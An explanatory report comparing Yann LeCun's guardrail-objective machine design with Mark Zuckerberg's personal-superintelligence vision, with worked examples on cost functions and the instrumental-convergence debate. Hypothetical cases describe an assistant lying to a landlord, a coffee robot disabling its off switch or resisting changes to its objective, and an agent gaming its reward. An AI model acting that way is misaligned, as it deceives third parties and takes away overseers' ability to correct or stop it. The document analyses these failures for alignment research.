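# Meta's two answers to what AI should serve: LeCun's guardrail objectives and Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence

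## What it means to state an alignment target

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that people intend. The term doesn't specify whom or what a system should be aligned with. To state an alignment target is to say whose goals or which values an AI system should serve, and within what limits.

Two proposals for such a target have come out of Meta. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, proposed machines that carry out the tasks people set them, subject to fixed safety objectives built into their design. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, promises every user a personal "superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human ability, that works for that user's own goals. Both would leave most goals to the user, but where LeCun would build limits into the machine, Zuckerberg relies mainly on a great many people having powerful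 AI of their own and being able to check one another.

### Targets and methods

If a woman tells her AI assistant to get her a flat that another family also wants, the assistant can write to the landlord, bid on the rent and send in her papers. It could also lie to the landlord about the other family. An alignment target is a statement of what the assistant should do for her and what it may not do to them. A method is a way of getting the assistant to behave like that. Engineers might train it on examples of honest negotiation, for instance, or build in a check on every outgoing message. Either the target or the method can fail on its own. A company may settle on honesty and still ship an assistant that lies, or it may ship one that obeys flawlessly but has no instruction to avoid harming anyone other than its user.

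The split is common. Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, finds it unsatisfying, partly because some targets are more practical to implement than others. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) attributes this difference to the data each target needs, which vary in cost and reliability. A company can ask the woman whether she is pleased with her assistant. To learn whether the assistant treated the other family fairly, the company would have to track down people who never used the product and may not know that an AI wrote to their landlord. A company that relies on cheap data will probably drift towards a target that counts only its users, whatever it has announced.

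Juggins breaks making a target into steps. Somebody starts with an idea, such as helpfulness, writes a detailed specification that outsiders can read and argue with, and then turns it into an encoding, the data or rules used in training. It is easy to stop at the idea, because a word like "helpful" sounds complete. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, skipped the specification in its early work on a "helpful and harmless" assistant. Crowd workers ranked the model's answers, and Anthropic used the rankings to train scoring models, which graded the assistant during training. In effect, "harmless" meant whatever those workers had preferred, plus whatever the scoring models had already learned from Reddit, StackExchange and Wikipedia edits. Later Anthropic wrote a list of principles, Claude's constitution, and trained on that.

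People also disagree about what they are trying to align. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe three ideals that share the name. Under "task reliability", an AI is aligned if it does what people want it to do, so an assistant that secures its user a flat passes. "Social judiciousness" concerns whether AI, as people actually deploy it, creates or worsens bad trends in society. Ten thousand such assistants bidding up a city's rents would fail this test even if every user were happy. "Takeover avoidance" concerns what a very capable future system is steering the world towards, and whether it would hide that aim until nobody could interfere. These ideals can conflict. Reducing a model's false statements makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation, but Jha and colleagues point out that researchers worried about takeover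 may object, because the same work makes a system with bad aims more competent.

### How a target gets into a machine

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. LeCun (2024), in a Harvard lecture titled *Objective-Driven AI*, said LLMs then typically had 1 billion to 500 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and were trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, each a word or a piece of one. To answer a question, the model produces one token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next.

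That loop contains no stated goal. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples or people's ratings to shift it towards the answers they prefer. The target ends up as a tendency spread across billions of numbers, so an inspector cannot read it in any line of the program.

A cost function puts the target in plain sight. It is a formula that gives each outcome a score, and the machine tries to make the score small. For the flat, suppose the formula charges 10 points if the woman loses it, and 1 point for every €100 of monthly rent above €1,500 if she wins it. To use the formula, the machine needs a world model, which is a learned model that predicts how the state of the world will change if it takes a given action. Here the world model has to predict how the landlord will respond to each offer. Planning is the search through possible courses of action for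 the one with the lowest predicted cost. With some invented predictions, the search might look like this:

| Plan | Rent offered | Predicted chance of winning | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the asking rent | €1,500 | 40% | 6.0 |
| Outbid the other family | €1,800 | 80% | 4.4 |
| Offer the asking rent and tell the landlord, falsely, that the family owes rent elsewhere | €1,500 | 90% | 1.0 |

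Outbidding, for instance, has a 20% chance of a 10-point penalty and an 80% chance of a 3-point penalty, for an expected penalty of 4.4. The third plan, lying, has a penalty of only 1, so the machine chooses it. Its search worked correctly, but the formula has no term for lying. If the formula's author added 50 points for any false statement, the lie's penalty would rise to 51 and the machine would outbid the family instead. That repair works only if the machine can tell that the statement is false, and it covers only the kinds of harm the author thought of.

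LeCun's slides call for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed, he added that LLMs currently rely on fine-tuning for this. An explicit formula is attractive because people can read it and argue about it before the machine acts.

An AI agent can take actions, such as sending an email, filling in a form or paying a deposit, as well as produce answers. Developers can build one around a fine-tuned LLM or around a planner with a cost function. Either way, a gap in its alignment target matters more once the agent has access to someone's accounts, because it can send a message without anyone reading it first.

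### Five questions for any stated target

LeCun's proposal is mostly engineering and Zuckerberg's is mostly politics, so a comparison needs questions that apply to both. The five below are this report's own, and neither man set out to answer them.

1. Whose goals count? *Alignment of Language Agents* lists the candidates as an individual, a group, a company, a country or all of humanity. Even the small matter of the flat involves the woman, the landlord, the rival family and the company that runs the assistant, which might earn a commission on the letting. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) uses the term "direct alignment" for a system that pursues its operator's goals regardless of what this does to others, and "social alignment" for the wider task of taking those others into account. An assistant that lies for its user can be perfectly aligned in the direct sense.

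2. What counts as serving them? The philosopher Iason Gabriel listed six possibilities in 2020, which *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) repeats: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interest or well-being, and values. They come apart quickly. The woman's instruction was to get the flat. Her intention was to get it at a rent she can pay. Her revealed preferences, meaning what her behaviour suggests, may point to somewhere grander, since she spends her evenings looking at penthouses. If she knew about the damp she might not want the flat at all, and her well-being might be better served by a shorter commute. Her values may rule out winning by a lie. An assistant that "helps her achieve her goals" could be doing any of these things. Nor can it settle the matter by watching her, because, as *AI Alignment Is Neither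 Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) puts the difficulty, behaviour gives only incomplete evidence of what people intend or value.

3. What prevails when those goals conflict with safety or with other people? A target that names both the user's wishes and the public good has said little until it ranks them. A complete ranking is too much to ask for. *Aligned with Whom?* treats ideal social alignment as unattainable in practice and settles for a partial ordering, in which society ranks some outcomes against each other and leaves other pairs unranked. Most people would agree that losing a flat is better than winning it with forged papers. They would not agree on whether a family with three children should come before a nurse who works nights nearby. A usable target can forbid the forgery and leave the second question to the landlord and the law.

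4. How would anyone notice failure? *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* proposes to treat alignment as a property relative to a specified target, one that people could in principle test. "Serve the user well" gives a tester very little to work with. "Never state a falsehood to a third party" gives more, but somebody still has to look in the right place. The woman sees that she has the keys. The evidence of the lie is in the landlord's inbox, and a satisfaction survey will never find it.

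5. Who is bound by the statement, and who can change it? A lecture slide binds nobody. A specification that a company trains its models on binds those models, until the company rewrites it. Juggins argues that "the target-setting process is where the power in the system resides", and separates targets that people fix once and for all from targets that they keep the power to revise. Each carries a risk. People's values change, so a permanent target may come to enforce yesterday's, while a target that a company can revise is only as firm as the company.

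The second and third questions matter most in the case of the flat, but the fifth matters more for Meta because the two proposals have such different standing.

### Who speaks for Meta

LeCun joined Meta, then called Facebook, in 2013 and founded its research laboratory, FAIR (originally Facebook AI Research, now Fundamental AI Research). He spent five years as its director and seven as chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. On 19 November 2025 he announced that he would leave at the end of the year. In his post, quoted by Channels TV (2025), he called his work on advanced machine intelligence a "research program" that he had pursued with colleagues and would continue at a startup. The startup, AMI Labs, aims to build world models (Smith, 2025).

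LeCun's safety proposal was also a research program, and it was never Meta policy. He presented it in a position paper and in lectures whose slides listed his affiliations as FAIR and New York University, where he is a professor. His Harvard slides listed Meta's own Llama 2 among the LLMs and declared that LLMs of this type "are doomed", but Meta released Llama 4 a year later. Meta did adopt his term "Advanced Machine Intelligence" internally, according to a remark by LeCun reported in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024), but the term names a research goal and doesn't govern what the company releases.

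Zuckerberg can commit the company. He set out his position in a 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, and at greater length in a 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, both signed by him and published on Meta's website. The essay moves between "I" and "we", so some of its forecasts and policy opinions may be only his own, but its list of commitments begins "At Meta, we will", and he acknowledges that Meta is "a founder-controlled company". Axios, in *Zuckerberg* (2026), also treated the essay as his plan for Meta. These are public promises by a chief executive, so they carry far more weight than a scientist's slides, but they are still less than a specification that engineers train models on.

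Meta Superintelligence Labs is the division that has to carry out the plan. Zuckerberg set it up in June 2025 under Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. It makes the Muse family of models and a personal agent also called Muse. FAIR, once the home of LeCun's programme, is now one of the division's groups.

On 22 November 2026, Wang also wrote on his own X account that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that improve their successors with less and less human work. Giella (2026) reported the post under his company title in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. The post is good evidence of what the head of Meta's AI division fears, but he was speaking for himself, so it does not change what Zuckerberg has said Meta's systems will serve.

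### The main documents

- 2022: LeCun's position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.
- 21 July 2023: LeCun (2023), the slides for a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.
- 28 March and 18 October 2024: LeCun's lectures at Harvard and at Columbia.
- 30 July 2025: Zuckerberg's letter, *Personal Superintelligence*.
- 28 July 2026: Zuckerberg's *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal.
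- 10 August 2026: Zuckerberg's essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which runs to about 6,500 words.

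## 2019 to 2022: LeCun's planning machine with a fixed cost

In September 2019, three years before LeCun published a design for a machine with fixed drives, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people were afraid of the wrong thing. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and argued that it does not supply the goal itself. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built a survival instinct into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. Intelligence also helped our primate ancestors win dominance, so people tend to assume that the two go together. AI systems never went through natural selection, they argued, so they need no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

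Zador and LeCun argued from other intelligent animals that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. The two men did expect AI to cause harm through weapons, lost jobs and inequality, and they thought talk of an accidental takeover distracted from those harms.

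LeCun's argument is about drives, and it works well against the fear of a machine that wants to rule, like a film villain. The critics who answered him worried instead that a machine could be dangerous without any drive for power.

### The coffee robot

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it under his post. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. An early commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that power and survival help with almost any goal. An AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, for example, would resist being shut down because it couldn't make money while off. Researchers call this argument instrumental convergence. A goal is instrumental if an agent pursues it for the sake of something else, and convergent if agents with very different final goals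 all have reason to pursue it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had been pressing LeCun on the point for some time, gave an example in the form of a Markov decision process (MDP). This is a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves from state to state by taking actions and collects rewards on the way. In Russell's example, a robot gets its only reward from fetching coffee. A human nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching coffee then includes pressing the button, even though the model includes no hatred or ambition.

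A milder version, in which the robot can only disable its own off switch, is easy to work through. Say the coffee is worth 1, the human will switch the robot off before it arrives with probability 0.1, and disabling the switch costs nothing. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it disables the switch, it gets 1. A designer who dislikes this can subtract a penalty from any plan that disables the switch:

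| Plan | No penalty | Penalty of 0.05 | Penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Disable the switch | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The penalty has to exceed 0.1, which is the probability of a shutdown multiplied by what the robot would lose. At exactly 0.1 the two plans tie. That product depends on the job. Suppose the robot has to bring 365 cups over a year, each worth 1, and there is a 0.1 chance that somebody will switch it off permanently on the first morning. The expected loss from a shutdown is now 36.5, so a penalty of 0.2 is too small to change which plan the robot chooses.

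### Brakes, and who has to think of them

LeCun wrote five replies. First, the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and you can turn it off. Second, designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. Third, they would have to be rather incompetent not to have a way of adding new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. Fourth, if those measures failed, even a superintelligent machine has a body that others can attack. Fifth, a second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win with similar computing resources, since specialised machines beat general ones. Later in the thread he compared the worry to complaining that cars without brakes would kill people, when there is no reason to leave out the brakes.

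The arithmetic supports LeCun for a single cup. Once the coffee is on the table, the robot gains nothing by disabling the switch, and before that a penalty of 0.2 is enough to deter it. The arithmetic gives less support to his claim that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, for which he again offered the orangutan as evidence. That may be true of animals, but a planner adds up scores, and protecting the switch is worth 0.1 or 36.5 to it whether or not anyone hardwired that goal.

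Russell's side objected that the robot would need too many brakes. A penalty for disabling the switch leaves the robot free to lock the kitchen door, hide, or talk the human out of switching it off, and any of these still scores above 0.9 if it works and carries no penalty. Richard Mallah, another participant, wrote that there were too many such caveats to add each one to an objective, and that companies would have strong reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough. Zador unintentionally gave an example of a missing caveat. He argued that killing humans would rarely be the best plan, because humans retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough not to care could put a force field around its off switch instead. A safeguard against killing would not have prevented this, and Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off was also among the things he was trying to avoid.

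Russell concluded that there was no hope of working out the right function in advance and putting it into the machine. LeCun argued that nobody had to, because societies have never foreseen every loophole in their laws either, and they correct the laws as problems appear. He cited his own employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximising click-throughs several years before and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell thought the same case proved his point. Facebook's system was not very intelligent, he argued, but it reached billions of people for hours every day, and the company had still given it the wrong objective.

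I think most readers would say both were right about Facebook. Their disagreement is about how far the example generalizes. The company could change the objective because nothing in its software worked against the change. LeCun hoped they could agree that objectives must be updatable because nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, that people must update them when bad effects emerge, and that there should be an easy way to train minor parts of them through interaction, much as parents teach children. He did not accept that designers might accidentally build a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective they could no longer modify.

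Instrumental convergence bears on that risk because a robot built to fetch coffee has reason to resist a change of objective, just as it has reason to resist being switched off. If it scores plans by its current objective, it will give a low score to a future in which it has a different objective and brings tea. People can therefore correct the machine later only if it lets them, and designers have to get that safeguard right beforehand too.

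Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought the main question was whether people can handle misaligned values. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success but Russell, given the stakes, would not. Weak agents with bad incentives had made only small, local mistakes, but Bengio worried that more powerful agents would find loopholes more easily and leave people less time to react.

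### Russell's alternative

Russell's own proposal was to stop building machines that treat their objective as fixed and known. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he co-wrote, quotes his line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" and then models a robot that is uncertain about what the human wants. Such a robot has a reason not to disable its off switch, because a human who reaches for the switch reveals something about the true objective.

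Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the coffee being worth 1 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −1, perhaps because of a heart condition. Disabling the switch and fetching the coffee has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot leaves the switch alone, and the human knows about the heart condition and uses the switch only when the coffee would do harm, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Leaving the switch alone is therefore the robot's best option, even though no one wrote a penalty for disabling it.

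The result holds only if the human is fairly sensible, or "not too irrational", as *The Off-Switch Game* puts it. If the human presses the switch at random half the time, the value of leaving the switch alone falls to 0.1, and the robot does better by disabling it. Bengio said in the thread that he liked the approach. LeCun did not adopt it. His 2022 machine is uncertain about the world, but its planner takes the cost as given.

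### How strong is the argument?

The coffee robot example shows that a bad objective can make resistance optimal, but not how common such objectives are or whether the resistance would ever be catastrophic.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) addressed the first of these with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite LeCun and Zador among those who attribute the worry to anthropomorphism, but they trace power-seeking to symmetries in the environment. In a simple example, an agent can end up in one of three lasting states. In one it is off, and it can reach the other two only by staying on. If each state is equally likely to be the one its reward function scores highest, staying on is the better choice for two reward functions in three. If staying on led to ten possible states instead of two, it would be better for ten in eleven. Turner and colleagues define power as, roughly,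 the best score an agent can reach from its current state, averaged over many possible goals. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2 because it offers only one outcome, while a state that offers a lasting choice between two outcomes has a power of 2/3.

The proofs concern optimal behaviour in finite models, and Turner and colleagues leave the step to trained, real-world systems to future work. The proofs also establish only what holds for most reward functions, and designers don't choose reward functions at random. LeCun could reply that his safeguard terms are a way of choosing one from the minority.

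The philosopher David Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorem of Turner and colleagues shows that many intelligent agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A takeover argument needs this claim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates it from two weaker claims that people often confuse with it: that power would help with many goals, and that many intelligent agents will actually pursue it. Money would help with many of his own goals, Thorstad writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

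Part of Thorstad's case rests on language models. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. One chat is thin evidence about what a powerful planner would do. Thorstad also grants that objectives could go badly wrong if designers had to formalise and hard-code them as simple instructions. He thinks future systems may not need this, since they can learn what people mean, but LeCun's machine has its basic objective hard-coded on purpose.

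### The 2022 architecture

In 2019, LeCun also told Russell that nobody yet had a good design for an autonomous, objective-driven machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. He wrote that until someone did, they were "arguing about the sex of angels".

In June 2022 he proposed one himself. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which he posted on the OpenReview website for public comment, describes a machine that learns how the world works mostly by watching it and then plans its actions. He said that almost all of the ideas came from earlier work. His contribution was a way of fitting them together. There are six modules, and a coffee robot will do to illustrate them:

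- The perception module takes in signals from the sensors and estimates the current state of the world. For this job it needs the cup, the machine, the floor and anyone standing on it, and it can ignore the wallpaper.
- The world model makes the predictions, and it also fills in what the sensors missed. LeCun regards it as the most complex piece.
- The cost module boils a state down to one number, which he calls energy and describes as the agent's level of discomfort.
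- The actor proposes sequences of actions, looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost, and sends commands to the motors.
- The short-term memory keeps past, present and predicted states together with their costs.
- The configurator is the executive. Given a task, it adjusts the other modules to suit, and it breaks a long job into subgoals.

LeCun assumes that all of these are differentiable, so the machine can calculate how a small change to one action would raise or lower the final cost. It can then adjust the whole plan to reduce that cost instead of trying actions at random. For choices between separate options, such as going left or right at a fork, he uses other search methods, including the tree search used in game-playing programs.

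### One planning cycle

The robot first estimates where everything is. The actor then proposes some actions, say the short way to the counter, past a hot stove. The world model predicts the state after each step, and the cost module scores each predicted state. The cost of the plan is the sum of those scores:

F(x) = Σ C(s[t]), for t from 1 to T

Here s[t] is the predicted state at step t, C is its cost, and T is the number of steps the robot looks ahead. Suppose the three steps past the stove score 1, 6 and 0, for a total of 7. The actor searches for a plan with a lower total and finds a way around the table that scores 1, 1 and 1. No other plan scores below 3, so the robot takes the first step, or the first few, around the table. It then looks again and makes a new plan, in case a child has run into the kitchen. It also stores the states and their costs for later training. Engineers have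 long controlled machines this way and call it model-predictive control. LeCun's change is to have the machine learn its world model and part of its cost.

Long tasks need planning at more than one level. Meta AI's preview *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (February 2022) illustrates this with a cook making crêpes. An observer can predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them and ladle the batter into a pan, but can't predict the exact path of the cook's hands for more than a moment. So an upper level of the machine plans in large steps, and each step becomes a condition that the level below has to meet, such as having the ingredients properly mixed.

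Predictions can also branch. If each step could turn out in two ways, ten steps give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible futures, and the machine has to sample or prune them. LeCun suggests that it could minimise the average cost over those futures, or the average combined with the variance, to reduce risk. The choice matters for safety because the average alone treats a one in a thousand chance of a scald costing 1,000 the same as a certain cost of 1, while including the variance penalises the riskier plan.

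### Deliberate and reactive modes

LeCun calls this planning Mode-2. It is slow, and the machine has a single world model, so it can deliberate about only one task at a time. For routine work he adds Mode-1, in which a trained policy module goes straight from the state to an action:

a[0] = A(s[0])

LeCun compares Mode-2 and Mode-1 to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 2 and System 1, slow reasoning and quick reaction. The machine works out good action sequences in Mode-2, and training then adjusts the policy module until its output comes close to them. The machine can then react without deliberating, much as a practised driver changes gear without thinking about it.

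The cost may not keep the machine safe in Mode-1, because the machine then chooses its action without using the cost or the world model. The cost module still scores the current state, but only to record the score. A robot that has learned a route around the kitchen table by planning it will follow that route without planning again. If the kitchen has changed since, no term in the cost will stop the robot before it moves. How much time the machine spends in Mode-1 is therefore a safety question, though LeCun treats it mainly as one of efficiency.

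### The cost formulas

The cost of a state has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers wire in and no training touches. TC is the trainable cost, or critic. Each is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

IC(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s), for i from 1 to k

TC(s) = Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s), for j from 1 to l

Each ICᵢ or TCⱼ stands for one behavioural drive, and the weights uᵢ and vⱼ determine how much it counts. The configurator sets the weights so that the machine can pursue different subgoals at different times.

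The critic's main job is to see trouble coming. The intrinsic cost measures only the discomfort of the state in front of it, real or imagined, and simulating a long future is expensive. So the memory keeps triplets of a time, a state and the intrinsic cost of that state, and the critic learns to predict the later costs from the earlier states. In the simplest version, training makes this error small:

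‖IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖²

Suppose the robot is still working but its battery is low, and the critic predicts that the intrinsic cost in half an hour will be 3. By then the battery is nearly flat and the intrinsic cost is 8. The squared error is 25, and training adjusts the critic to predict a higher cost the next time the battery is low. The robot can then head for the charger without simulating the next half hour. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to pain and the critic's forecast to fear, and he expects that machines of this type "will inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions".

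In slides for an April 2022 talk, LeCun (2022) also made the critic the module that "implements subgoals", such as getting the coffee. But a critic that has learned only to predict pain and hunger wouldn't obviously predict a lower cost for getting coffee, unless the engineers have written something into the intrinsic cost that coffee improves. The paper mentions a drive for "fulfilling a particular program", and it allows a critic term to come from imitation, where the machine watches an expert and infers what the expert was trying to achieve. It doesn't explain how a user's request would become a term in the cost.

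### What goes into the intrinsic cost

LeCun's examples for a robot start with pain, hunger and "instinctive fears", which measure conditions such as an overloaded joint, dangerous heat, chemicals or voltage, excessive power use and a low battery. A legged robot might also get a drive to stand up and walk. Curiosity about new situations and satisfaction in actions that visibly affect the world would help it learn. The social drives are the most interesting for alignment. The machine would find human company and praise rewarding, feel "good" when it perceived joy in nearby humans, and find their pain unpleasant, which LeCun likens to empathy. Wielding a dangerous tool would raise the cost. Meta AI added the "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints", which looks more like a rule than anything else on these lists.

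In the 2019 Facebook thread, LeCun summed up his view by pasting a magazine passage that said robots would not be built with human drives such as hunger, power, reproduction and self-preservation. Russell objected that self-preservation would emerge whether or not anyone built it in. Somewhat surprisingly, LeCun proposed in 2022 to build some of it in, as hunger and pain. A robot that avoids fire and recharges itself poses little danger, and an industrial robot without such terms would soon be wrecked. But these terms add to the instrumental reasons for self-preservation, so anyone setting the penalty for disabling an off switch would have to account for them too.

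LeCun prefers giving a machine objectives to alternatives such as programming each response by hand. A programmed response breaks when conditions change. With an objective, he argues, the machine can find a new way to satisfy it, and writing an objective is much less work than writing a complete behaviour. But the machine may also find a way that nobody wanted. For example, a machine built to feel discomfort at human pain could reduce that discomfort by leaving the room instead of calling a doctor. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique published on LessWrong, Steven Byrnes argued that the paper gives no workable account of which objectives to build in.

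### What "immutable" secures

LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, "not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", to prevent behavioural collapse or a drift towards bad behaviour. Training adjusts numbers until the cost goes down. If it could adjust the numbers inside the pain formula, the quickest way to lower the cost of pain would be to make the formula return zero, and the robot would then register no cost for standing in the fire. Freezing the formula prevents this, and it also means that engineers can still find the term they wrote in the machine, unchanged, years later.

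The choice of plan also depends on the weights. Suppose there is one intrinsic term, the pain of a nearby person, with weight u, and one critic term, the work still to do, with weight v. A fast plan finishes the work but spills coffee on someone, for a pain score of 10. A slow plan hurts nobody but leaves work that scores 4.

| Weights | Cost of the fast plan | Cost of the slow plan | The robot chooses |
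|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = 1 | 10 | 4 | Slow |
| u = 0.3, v = 1 | 3 | 4 | Fast |
| u = 1, v = 3 | 10 | 12 | Fast |

The pain formula is the same in every row. In the middle row the configurator lowered the weight on pain, and in the last it left that weight alone and raised the one on urgency. So a rule that fixes u would not be enough. Engineers would also have to cap v, or else set an absolute limit, so that the planner rejects any plan that crosses it, whatever the other terms add up to. The 2022 formulas contain no such limit, so every term can be traded against the others.

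LeCun saw part of the problem and warned that a complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He proposed that the configurator should change only the weights of the intrinsic cost, though it could reshape the critic more freely. But the changes in the table are all to weights, so this limit would still allow them. He also called the configurator, which sets those weights, "the most mysterious" part of the proposal and left open how it could learn to divide a task into subgoals. If engineers trained it simply to keep the total cost low, it could learn to turn down whichever term was adding most to the total, which is the collapse that immutability was supposed to prevent.

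The intrinsic cost has a frozen formula, but its value also depends on a state that the perception module has estimated or the world model has predicted, and the machine learns both of those modules. Thorstad recalls an agent whose designers rewarded it for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering, while its reward function kept working as written.

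In 2019, LeCun's reason for calm was that people would be able to "directly modify their intrinsic objective function" when a machine misbehaved, which they can't do with a human being. His 2022 paper closes that part of the machine to external modification. The two positions may be compatible, if he meant that the makers can still replace the module but nobody else can change it in use. He had also said in 2019 that handlers should be able to train part of the objective, which they could do through the critic in the 2022 design. But blocking external changes also prevents an owner from correcting a mistake unless someone is authorized to make changes, and the paper does not specify who that would be.

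### Whose goals this machine would serve

LeCun's design implies an alignment target, though he did not write the paper to state one. The machine's ultimate goal is to minimise its intrinsic cost over the long run, and engineers choose what that cost contains. The machine would therefore serve its makers' idea of a well-behaved creature, with the configurator adjusting the weights for each task. Other people count because the formula includes their company, praise, joy and pain, and the weights determine how much. The person who asks for the coffee has no special standing, and the machine treats the request as a subgoal to meet as long as it is compatible with its drives. From 2023 LeCun gave such requests their own objective and began calling the fixed terms around it guardrails.

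## 2023 to 2025: Guardrail objectives and safety as engineering

In LeCun's talks from 2023 on, the machine searches for the sequence of actions that minimizes the total of two kinds of objective. The task objective measures how far a predicted outcome is from the goal somebody has set. LeCun described the guardrail objectives on his slides for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety".

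LeCun drew this as a diagram. As a formula, with weights that the diagram leaves out, it is:

F = K(s[T]) + Σ wᵢ Gᵢ(s[t]), for every guardrail i and every step t from 1 to T

Here s[t] is the predicted state at step t, K is the task cost, Gᵢ is the harm that guardrail i measures, and wᵢ is the weight given to that harm. The task cost depends only on the plan's final state, while the guardrails score every state along the way. A robot that knocks somebody over and then delivers the coffee still achieves the lowest possible task cost, so only a guardrail can penalize the collision.

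LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that the search happens "at runtime" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He pointed out that engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the early 1960s. Because the machine plans after it has been trained, its owner can give it a new goal, and its maker can add a new rule, without retraining it.

### A robot with three plans

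Suppose a delivery robot has three plans and one guardrail, which measures harm to people. The fast route has a task cost of 2 but hits a child, for a harm of 1. The slow route costs 5 and doing nothing costs 10, and neither hurts anyone. The choice depends on the harm weight w:

| Rule | Fast route | Slow route | Do nothing | The robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | Fast |
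| w = 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | Tie |
| w = 5 | 7 | 5 | 10 | Slow |
| Hard constraint: no harm allowed | Excluded | 5 | 10 | Slow |

With any weight below 3, the robot hits the child because the time saved outweighs the harm. A tester who tried a weight of 5 on this street would approve it. But if roadworks close the slow route, the robot hits the child, because the fast route has a penalty of 7 and doing nothing has a penalty of 10. Preventing this would take a weight above 8. A hard constraint, the kind of absolute limit that the 2022 formulas lacked, keeps the robot still in that case.

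Real predictions are uncertain, which makes the weight harder to set. If the world model gives the fast route a 1% chance of hitting the child, the average harm is only 0.01, and the weight has to exceed 300 before the robot takes the slow route. LeCun's slides allow planning for the worst case instead of the average. The robot would then treat the 1% chance as a certain collision, and a weight above 3 would be enough again. But a child could also run out on the slow route. If the worst case on both routes is a collision, the guardrail penalises both equally, and the robot takes the fast one until the weight passes 8. Above that, it stops making deliveries.

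A hard constraint has the same difficulty. If it forbids every plan with any chance of harm, the robot never leaves the depot. If it allows plans with up to a one in 10,000 chance of harm, somebody has to choose and justify that threshold.

LeCun also wants guardrails at every level of planning. His usual example of such planning is a trip from his New York office to Paris. A guardrail at the upper level could reject a plan to steal a car. Guardrails at lower levels would have to protect a child on the pavement, because the upper level predicts only coarse outcomes such as being "at the airport". LeCun told Fridman that nobody yet knew how to train a system to learn the right levels.

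### Penalty or prohibition?

LeCun usually talks about guardrails as though they are hard constraints. In a July 2025 interview with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, he described a system that "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). In mathematics, "subject to" introduces a condition that a solution must meet, however well it scores on the objective. He also called such a system "safe by construction".

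LeCun's diagrams, however, label the guardrails as costs, which the machine minimises together with the task cost, as it would penalties. At first, he had no working example to settle the matter. In a WIRED interview reposted by AIPressRoom, he said that objective-driven AI was a new architecture and that "we don't have any demonstration of it".

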